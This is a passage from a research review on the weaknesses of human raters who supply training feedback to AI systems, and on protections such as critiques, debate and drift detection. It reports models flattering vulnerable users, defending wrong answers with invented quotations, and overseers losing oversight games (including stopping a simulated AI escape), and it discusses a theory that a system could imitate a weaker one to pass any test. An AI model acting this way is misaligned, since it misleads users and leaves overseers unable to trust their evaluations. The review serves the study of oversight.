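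Williams and colleagues cite two further pieces of evidence, but neither adds much. The first is the experiment by Wen and colleagues with human raters, which is now much weaker evidence because of the missing stories. The second is that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. These cases fit their account, but there are too few to tell whether the cause was the training or the kind of people who use companion apps.

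They also argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals information about them.

### When the system can't see who wants approval

A model can target vulnerable users only if it has some sign of who they are. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens without a clear sign. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 percent, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues also used.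 Half of the posts came from people the forum had blamed.

Without any validation-seekers in training, the model sided with blamed posters about 34 percent of the time, the same as before training. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. The model could still tell blamed posters from blameless ones about as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave people no measurable protection. Across the runs with about 25 or 50 percent validation-seekers, support for blamed posters rose by 11.1 points with that request and 12.7 points without it.

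When the model could read each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in the therapy setting. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were to blame, and with other blamed posters less often than before training. A chatbot is therefore more likely to target particular users if it remembers them, and more likely to become too agreeable with everyone if it knows little about them. These users were simulated too, and the main results come from one small model. But five of six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy also sided more often than their base models with blamed posters who asked for honesty.

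Standard sycophancy and empathy tests largely missed the shift, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users they train on. If flattery drives away raters who want criticism, that mix will shift toward those who seek validation, and the next round of training could make the model even more agreeable.

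## When the rater cannot tell whether the output is right

Even a rater who wants honest answers and doesn't like flattery has to be able to recognize mistakes. The competence gap is the difference between what a rater would need to do to judge an output correctly and what they can do in the time given. It widens when raters have less time, information or skill, or when outputs become harder to judge or their mistakes less visible.

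### Sensitivity and the tendency to approve

An approval rate reflects both how well a rater can tell correct outputs from wrong ones and how readily they approve any output. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose each output gives the rater an impression of how correct it is, and that impressions of correct outputs and of wrong outputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is how much higher the average impression is for correct outputs than for wrong ones. The rater approves an output if the impression exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold means a stronger *tendency to approve*.

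An unbiased rater puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. The share of correct verdicts is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. A sensitivity (d′) of 2 gives 84 percent correct verdicts, 1 gives 69 percent, and 0.2 gives 54 percent, compared with 50 percent from tossing a coin.

The next table moves the threshold up by one standard deviation for a strict rater and down by one for a lenient rater. Each cell gives the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, then the share of wrong ones:

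| Sensitivity | Strict rater | Unbiased rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 2% | 84%, 16% | 98%, 50% |
| 1 | 31%, 7% | 69%, 31% | 93%, 69% |
| 0.2 | 18%, 14% | 54%, 46% | 86%, 82% |

At a sensitivity of 0.2, being correct raises an output's chance of approval by only 5 to 8 percentage points, while having a lenient rater instead of a strict one raises it by 68. At a sensitivity of zero, approval depends only on the rater's tendency to approve.

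Sensitivity can fall without any change in the rater. In the earlier example of fooling, raters accepted 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 1.8. After training made the wrong answers more convincing, the same raters accepted 60 percent of them, and their sensitivity fell to 1.0.

The gap also leads raters to reject correct outputs (false negatives), and this becomes the more common error as a system improves. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers are correct and an unbiased rater has a sensitivity (d′) of 1. The rater rejects about 302 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and approves the other 6 wrong ones. About 96 percent of the rejections are mistakes. Approving everything would give more correct verdicts but catch no wrong answers. If the rater tends to reject a particular kind of correct answer, such as those that use an unfamiliar method, training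 on these verdicts will make the system produce fewer such answers.

### When the experts' solutions contain the error

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The same formula can be written in many equivalent forms, so the researchers asked for numerical answers, which a program could compare with the specialists' own. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with web search and code execution, solved 49 problems for an average of under $3 each.

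The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they reviewed these with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. Even its one remaining failure, on a problem that no system solved, involved some play on the wording of the question.

People supplied the numbers in this study's answer key, although nobody judged an answer by how convincing it looked. A system trained against the original key would have earned reward for repeating their mistakes. The specialists could find those mistakes once Astra's disagreement gave them a reason to look, so on these problems they seem to have lacked a reason to check more than the skill to do it. If Astra had made the same error as a specialist, the two answers would have matched and counted as correct.

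Weaker systems made errors that were easier to see. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which solved 34 and 21 problems, used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime on a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46, made subtler mistakes, such as a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. If this pattern is general, a rater's sensitivity will fall as systems improve, even without deception, because the obvious mistakes will disappear first. The evidence here is limited, since Opus failed only four problems and produced no valid output on one of them.

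### More proofs than people can read

A proof is harder to check than a number because a reader has to follow every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

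If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years. The three withdrawals include only faulty manuscripts found in a day, so they are weak evidence of how many of the 722 are faulty.

Computer checking can close much of this gap. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the program. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any. Good writing can't get a flawed proof past Lean, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper.

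theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes the blog's finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the main result. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript, for example, concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves a lesser result from the same manuscript. Comparing two statements is much easier than following a long proof, so a person can do this part of the job well. For many of the manuscripts, though, nobody had yet made such checks systematically when Xena published the post.

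### Faults that people still find

Experts can still find fault with the parts of research that come before a calculation. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, without measurements, that AI systems asked to propose new physics problems dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. If a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and the systems aren't good at this either.

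To notice these faults, a rater needs to know what the work is for, but doesn't need to follow a difficult derivation. So a physicist may be unable to fault a system's calculation but still see that it wasn't worth doing.

The competence gap therefore has to be measured task by task. A model's overall ability is a poor guide to it.

### What raters fall back on

A rater who can't check an answer can still consider whether its source has been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on how well this works.

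Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

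The table gives the share of people who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

In the last two rows, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The model argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct one. With feedback, people followed a previously reliable model far more often than an unreliable one. Without feedback, they followed the unreliable model slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

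The first two rows come from two experiments run at different times. The experiment behind the last two rows assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern, so timing doesn't explain it.

Feedback didn't fully protect people, either. Among those who were unsure, 61 percent followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times, although this group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. A good record also made the adviser's wrong answers more persuasive. Of the confident people who had seen it succeed four times, two thirds gave up a correct answer on its advice.

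Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which a model disagreed with someone, leaving out those where the model's record could distort the comparison. People adopted the model's answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 71 percent when it was false. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to whether the answer was true was only about 0.3, and they had a strong tendency to approve. Confident people accounted for most of the difference. The researchers estimate that people who were 90 percent confident adopted true answers about 17 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 1 point for people who were 50 percent confident.

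Feedback seems to have mainly changed how readily people approved answers. In the first experiment, the adviser got people to accept its answers between 61 and 95 percent of the time, depending on its record, yet they accepted false answers about as often as true ones (82 percent for false, 76 percent for true). They had learned something about how far to trust the adviser but were no better at telling which of its arguments were sound.

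People without feedback noticed some of the adviser's mistakes. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81 percent of the true answers they had initially disagreed with and 48 percent of the false ones. But resisting several false answers didn't make them warier of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

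The researchers also conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it when they see evidence of error. In the fourth experiment, which compared a model with human advisers, people switched to the model's answer in 83 percent of first disagreements and to the human's in 50 percent. After the model had given four correct answers, people switched to its answer 90 percent of the time, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. They switched 55 percent of the time after it had given two right answers and two wrong ones.

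A good record may still add something. Another comparison, which the team had not planned in advance, found a rise from 74 to 90 percent. In the third experiment, the reliable adviser also did much better when people could see that it had been right (67 percent against 38).

People who rated their knowledge of a subject higher gave more accurate answers at first, but the model persuaded them about as often as anyone else. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so this doesn't show how real experts would respond. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade. The model was more persuasive when its opening message included flattery, but flattery wasn't varied at random, so it may not have been the cause.

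These participants were choosing their own answers, not scoring outputs for training. They earned nothing extra for being right, most were undergraduates, and the adviser often deliberately argued for something false. A paid annotator has more reason to be careful. But an annotator who never learns which approved answers were wrong has little basis for adjusting their trust, like the groups without feedback.

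### Oversight as a contest of ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to model how fast oversight gets worse as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. A Guard tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, tries to get past the Guard. Each has an Elo score for the game, as chess players do. If the scores are G and H, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the scores are equal, 24 percent when the Houdini leads by 200 points, and 9 percent when it leads by 400.

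Skill at a particular game stays flat while a player is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once there is nothing more to learn. A much smarter opponent has no advantage at tic-tac-toe, because both players can already play perfectly. When both players are in the rising stage and each point of general ability adds half a point of skill, a 400-point lead in ability becomes a 200-point lead in the game.

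The researchers had language models play four games and fitted these lines to the results. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
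| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. All four estimates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain helps only if the game favors the Guard. Suppose each point of ability adds one point of skill at the game. If players of equal ability are evenly matched, each 200-point step succeeds 24 percent of the time, so two in a row succeed 6 percent of the time, which is worse than the 9 percent for a single 400-point step. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, two 200-point steps succeed 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the single step.

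More ability didn't always make the Houdini better at deceiving. In the programming game, stronger Houdinis won more often because their flaws were more likely to work as intended, but the Guard caught working flaws at about the same rate whichever model had written them. In the other three games, greater ability improved the Guard's play more than the Houdini's.

The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without leveling off and that the checks in a chain are independent. The models misbehaved because they were instructed to. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena scores, which come from human votes and so reflect style as well as ability.

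Most importantly for human raters, no people played the game, so the results can illustrate how quickly a rater might fall behind but don't measure it. A person's skill stays roughly constant while models improve. If the formula held for people, a rater's odds of success would fall tenfold for every 400 points the system gained in the game.

### What passing a test cannot show

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out limits that apply whatever the size of the gap. The theory sorts everything an evaluator might see into cells of things the evaluator can't tell apart. Any verdict based on what the evaluator perceives must be the same for everything in a cell. If a rater can't distinguish a sound proof from a copy with a subtle flaw at step 40, the rater must either approve both, a false positive on the flawed copy, or reject both, a false negative on the sound proof.

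Comparing the evaluator's cells with those of the system under test leads to an asymmetry:

- If the system can't tell two questions apart and they have no correct answer in common, it must get one of them wrong. A test that includes both will expose it.
- If the system makes every distinction that the evaluator makes, there is a way for it to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply. The evaluator can't tell whether it also makes finer distinctions.

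Passing therefore shows only the minimum a system can distinguish. A system could also imitate a weaker one exactly, and behavioral tests alone would not reveal the difference. Harder questions don't solve this, because the same evaluator still has to judge the replies.

Raters also get no warning when they reach the limit of what they can judge. If two outputs look the same to a rater, examining each one separately won't reveal that they differ. Approval from a rater who can't see a flaw also looks the same as approval from one who checked and found none. The physics specialists found out because a system disagreed with them.

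These results depend on strong assumptions, including that an agent's response depends only on what it perceives of the current input. This excludes memory, and with it raters who learn or change as they work. An agent may also be able to distinguish inputs without being able to use the distinction. For example, a program that copies its input "distinguishes" every question but can't answer any. Mahran proves that a passing strategy exists, but not that a real system could find it or carry it out. Exact imitation also requires knowing how the weaker system would behave, and an evaluator may detect an imperfect copy. The theory describes what an evaluator can't rule out, whereas Engels and colleagues try to estimate how likely oversight is to fail.

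Cells are also all-or-nothing, so they can't represent a rater who has only a little information, such as one with a sensitivity of 0.2. If a hundred such raters made independent errors, averaging their impressions would multiply the sensitivity by ten, the square root of a hundred, and raise the share of correct verdicts from 54 to 84 percent. But if all hundred miss the same gap at step 40, averaging won't reveal it. Under Mahran's theory, an additional evaluator helps only by telling apart two things that none of the others can.

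## Protections, and which of the two failures each one addresses

Developers can protect scores by helping raters find mistakes, by detecting or limiting changes in the raters, or by collecting ratings only after people have seen how an output turned out. Some of these protections interfere with each other. For example, experience makes raters better at finding mistakes but also exposes them to more of the system's output.

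### More time and expertise

Skilled raters with plenty of time still miss many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. They still caught far fewer bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews, and that gaps in their knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs mattered less.

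Extra time helps only if raters use it to check more. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. Large increases in time spent did not consistently come with higher accuracy.

Practice seems to help more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later round with the same pool. Weaker raters may have dropped out in between, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

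### Critiques written by a model

A critique points the rater to possible mistakes. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write them. Contractors inserted bugs into code and rated several critiques of it, a reward model learned to predict those ratings, and training pushed CriticGPT toward critiques with high predicted ratings. Because this is also RLHF, the critic could learn to make convincing but empty complaints. The inserted bugs limit that risk, because a contractor who planted a bug can easily tell whether the critique found it.

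People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, though not more thorough than the model's own. They also invented fewer bugs than the model did alone. Longer critiques reported more bugs, both real and invented.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a spurious complaint.

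Nobody in this study trained a new model on the assisted ratings, so the study can't show that better bug-finding leads to better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If the new biases are consistent, a model could learn to exploit them in training, as models do with the old ones.

### When the helper sways the rater

Help from an AI can make raters worse at catching that AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried one method in which Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order, and another in which Gemini split the task into parts and completed those it was confident about. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of a fact-checking assistant, and the most successful showed only search results and quotations from web pages, without a verdict.

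| Help given | Raters' accuracy where the model was wrong | Raters' accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers with reasons | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Task split into parts | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |
| Search results and quotations only | 61.5% → 64.0% | Up 8.0 points |

The first two rows give the majority verdicts of three people, and the third gives individual verdicts on the 280 sentences the assistant was least sure about. The tasks also differed, so only the direction of the results can be compared across rows. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that they did not assign help in a way that isolates its effect.

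People corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but this didn't show in overall accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 percent with candidate answers and rose to 64.5 percent with the split task. Offering alternatives didn't prevent the drop in corrections. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on one set of tasks and 16 percent on another.

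In the study by Jain and colleagues, adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the assistant was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong. These effects changed with practice. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A developer therefore has to keep testing an assistant as its users improve.

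Helpers can also make raters agree with each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a conference submission based on one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected careless reviews, or it may have directed everyone to the same points. Either way, agreement among raters who share a helper is weaker evidence than agreement among raters who worked separately.

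One way to keep human judgments independent is to collect them separately and decide afterwards which to use. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen the quotations. This method was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues had less success. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent, but across 260 setups their selection rules averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

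### Debate before a human judge

Debate gives the rater an opponent's reply to every argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for three rounds over opposite answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. A tool marked quotations that matched the text. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after questioning a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for either answer, and 60 percent with no help.

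When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. When an opponent could reply, persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But this result depends on the quotation tool. Wen and colleagues' reading model, working with the same collection of stories, defended wrong answers with invented quotations. Without the tool, a debater could do the same, and a judge who can't see the story couldn't tell that the quotations were invented.

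*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after hearing from a single adviser, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Guessing would give 50 percent, so part of the gain from debate could come from people dropping a false belief without learning the right answer. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

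*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after input from a single adviser. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a debate limited to one turn neither helped nor hurt.

A debate might also change the judge. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some people about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, up from 50.6 percent before, but the result was not statistically clear. If the effect is real, the debate improved their judgment, though the effect of a misleading debate could presumably carry over to other claims in the same way. Each person in the study judged only one debate so that it couldn't affect their next verdict, but an annotator might judge hundreds.

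### New raters or practiced ones?

Replacing raters regularly limits how much a system can change any one of them. It also removes one of the conditions, described earlier, under which training rewards such changes. It doesn't protect against raters being fooled, because a trick that works on people in general will also work on the new raters.

It also discards experience. In the fact-checking study, new raters made about 25 mistakes per hundred sentences and practiced ones about 17. Majority voting among new raters, with an average of 5.5 per sentence, made up most of the difference. The majority was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for one practiced rater. A developer can therefore make up for some lost experience by using more raters, at five or six times the price, provided the new raters don't all make the same mistake.

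Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time, because raters differ in strictness. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a rater can be stricter than others on graded questions and more lenient about deal-breaking faults, so one correction per rater isn't enough. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. Keeping the same rater makes the batches comparable, but that rater is also the most exposed to the system.

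A developer could try to give raters experience before exposing them to the system in training, by having them practice on other systems' output, using items with known answers. This wouldn't remove the exposure people get in daily life, since even new recruits may already use chatbots every day.

### Control items that reveal drift

Having two raters score the same outputs can reveal that one has become more lenient than the other, but not that both have. *Reliability of AI Agents* acknowledges that a shared drift would look the same as a change in the system. Detecting it requires raters to rescore a fixed set of outputs over time.

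*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that voters increasingly chose "both are bad" for 17 of the 18 models. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, so an unchanged model would appear to worsen by more than 8 points in half a year. Subtracting the monthly change on pairs that did not include the model reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

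The large set of controls gave a much steadier correction than the single repeated idea that Zhang and colleagues used for each scientist.

Control items can't show what caused the drift, and they measure it only for outputs similar to the controls. If raters grow harsher about an old style and more generous about a new one, a correction based on old-style controls will shift the new style's scores in the wrong direction. Developers can reduce this problem by regularly adding recent outputs to the control set while keeping enough old ones to compare ratings across periods.

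### Has the system changed, or the judge?

A falling score can mean that the system got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a statistical method for telling these apart when the judge is a language model, which its provider may update without notice:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside "anchor" items with fixed human scores and records how far the judge's scores differ from them.
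2. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor.
3. One statistical test looks for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Another looks for a drop in scores on new outputs.
4. If only the second test raises an alarm, the method blames the system. If the anchor test raises one first, alone or within a set window after the other, it blames the judge.

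Each test works like a series of bets that something has changed. To detect a harsher judge, the anchor test multiplies its stake by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) after every anchor, where g is the current gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, g₀ is its original average, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 times its starting value. The test bets separately on harshness and leniency and raises an alarm if either stake reaches that level, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however often the developer looks. Repeating a standard significance test as data arrive, which is the usual practice, raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed.

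In Li's experiments, the method detected an unannounced change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When a stricter grading prompt distorted the main scores, the method correctly attributed the distortion to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

With human raters, the method would be slower. If a rater becomes harsher by a tenth of the scale, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, the stake then grows by 5 percent per anchor and takes 76 anchors to reach 40. At three minutes each, rating these old items would take nearly four hours, and the rater may start to recognize them.

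The verdict "the judge changed" would also mean less for human raters, because using a chatbot can change its users but not a separate model judge. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out the system as the cause of the change. The anchor test can also raise an alarm when a rater has learned to judge better, though that rater's scores should move closer to the anchors' human scores if those are reliable. The test doesn't detect fooling, because raters' scores on the anchors stay the same when new outputs exploit a weakness the raters always had.

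### Warnings about persuasion

A warning is meant to keep people's views from being changed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a model instructed to shift their political views. Some first read that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. This warning reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (95 percent interval, 36.8 to 59.5), or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling participants as well which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

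Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) likewise found that a hands-on lesson about how models work reduced persuasion without changing trust. But *Just the Facts*, described earlier, found that telling people an AI would try to change their belief in a conspiracy theory did not clearly protect them. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments.

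Raters mostly need to resist bad arguments and accept good ones. The political questions had no answer key, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade. If it only made them harder to persuade, it would protect a rater's standards but also lead the rater to dismiss sound explanations of correct answers. The experiments also measured attitudes right after one conversation, and a rater who sees the same warning before every batch may stop noticing it.

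### Rating after the result

People who rate advice usually have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence their guess. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a buyer that a television has 8K resolution, and the buyer is 90 percent sure that it does. On the scale used by Liang and colleagues, a suitable product at the lowest price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The buyer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the chatbot on that basis, but the television is worth −1. If the buyer rates the chatbot after opening the box, the rating no longer depends on the guess.

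Training on real purchases would be slow and expose people to the consequences of bad advice, so Liang and colleagues simulated the purchases. After talking to the chatbot, a simulated customer chose a product or bought nothing, learned whether the choice met the requirement, and only then compared the service with another one. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcome, and the chatbot trained on 10,000 such comparisons.

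In the test with real buyers described earlier, this chatbot led to better purchases than the one trained on immediate ratings. Buyers rated this chatbot about the same before they learned the result (3.69) as after (3.71). The training seems to have carried over a little to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, this chatbot scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

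Scoring in hindsight directly addresses fooling, because the AI gains nothing from a false claim if the rater can check it before scoring. It also protects against some changes in the rater, such as unjustified trust that a bad result would correct, but not against a change in what the rater wants. Someone converted by a month of conspiracy videos would look back and approve of them. Waiting could even make this worse, since a longer training horizon gives slow influence more time to work.

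The simulation worked partly because the simulator had a list of product features. Nobody has such a list for a new drug or a long-term investment, so a simulated result is only another model's prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot still has no incentive to distort the simulation, because its words don't affect what the simulator predicts. But a mistaken simulator would reward bad advice. Liang and colleagues also expect difficulty when consequences unfold over many stages.

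*Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids both simulation and waiting by training on past events. The model predicts an outcome from information available at the time, and the prediction is scored against what happened. This suits forecasting, but past data don't show what would have happened if someone had followed the model's advice. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests watching for later actions, such as a returned item or a canceled booking, and trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Politeness doesn't distort actions as it does ratings, but actions have their own biases.

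Knowing the outcome can also distort judgment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, lists several experiments in which jurors and magistrates showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A rater with the same bias would penalize sensible advice that failed through bad luck, and training might then make the system too cautious.

### Costs and coverage

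| Protection | Failure it addresses | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| More time and expertise | Fooling | Paid hours and more exposure to the system |
| Critiques by a model | Fooling | Invented faults, and raters who defer to the critic |
| Evidence without a verdict | Fooling | Little benefit once raters have practice |
| Debate | Fooling | More to read, and a need for evidence the judge can trust |
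| Fresh raters | Changing | Less experience, or more ratings per item |
| Repeated control items | Changing (detection only) | Extra ratings, and blindness to drift on new kinds of output |
| Drift attribution | Changing (detection only) | Many repeated items with reliable scores |
| Persuasion warnings | Changing | Possible resistance to good arguments |
| Rating after the result | Fooling, and changes that the result can correct | Delay or dependence on a simulator |

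## Which failure dominates as outputs outrun the rater

As outputs improve, raters recognize fewer of the remaining mistakes, so they are more easily fooled by wrong answers. Earlier outputs may also have shaped whatever raters rely on instead of checking. Both failures could therefore grow, and which one matters more depends partly on how we compare them.

### Three meanings of "dominates"

One failure can dominate by producing more of the undeserved score, by doing more harm, or by being harder to correct. In the earlier example, a chatbot's ratings rose by 2.0 points, of which 0.5 came from better answers, 0.7 from exploiting errors users already made, and 0.8 from changes in the users themselves. Change produced slightly more of the undeserved score than fooling did. But if the users had only got used to a new layout, while the exploited errors concerned drug doses, fooling would do far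 more harm.

Changed tastes are harder to correct than mistaken ratings. In an afternoon, a pharmacist can mark the wrong doses that raters missed, but users whose tastes have changed will bring them to the next model they rate, and the developer may have no record of what they used to like.

Even the shares depend on the test, since the shift in those users had lowered their ratings of old answers.

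### The argument that change takes over

The case for change runs as follows:

1. As the competence gap grows, raters get worse at detecting mistakes.
2. Raters who can't detect mistakes rely on trust and habit.
3. Earlier outputs shape that trust and those habits.
4. The score therefore comes to reflect what earlier outputs did to the rater, more than the quality of the output in front of them.

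The best supported of these steps is that raters get worse at finding mistakes, at least on tasks without an outside check. But this doesn't suggest that raters will be changed rather than fooled, because a rater who can't find mistakes is also easier to fool.

The evidence that raters then rely on trust is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but that conclusion seems too strong. People did not get worse where the model was wrong, and we would expect good advice to help more than bad.

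Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with the AI to a bare statement of its answer. The statement persuaded 17 percent of people, and the conversations persuaded 42 percent. If people had relied mainly on the source, the statement should have worked nearly as well, so the arguments seem to have mattered more. That is closer to fooling. But these people started out confident in the right answer, and someone who didn't know it might accept a bare statement more readily.

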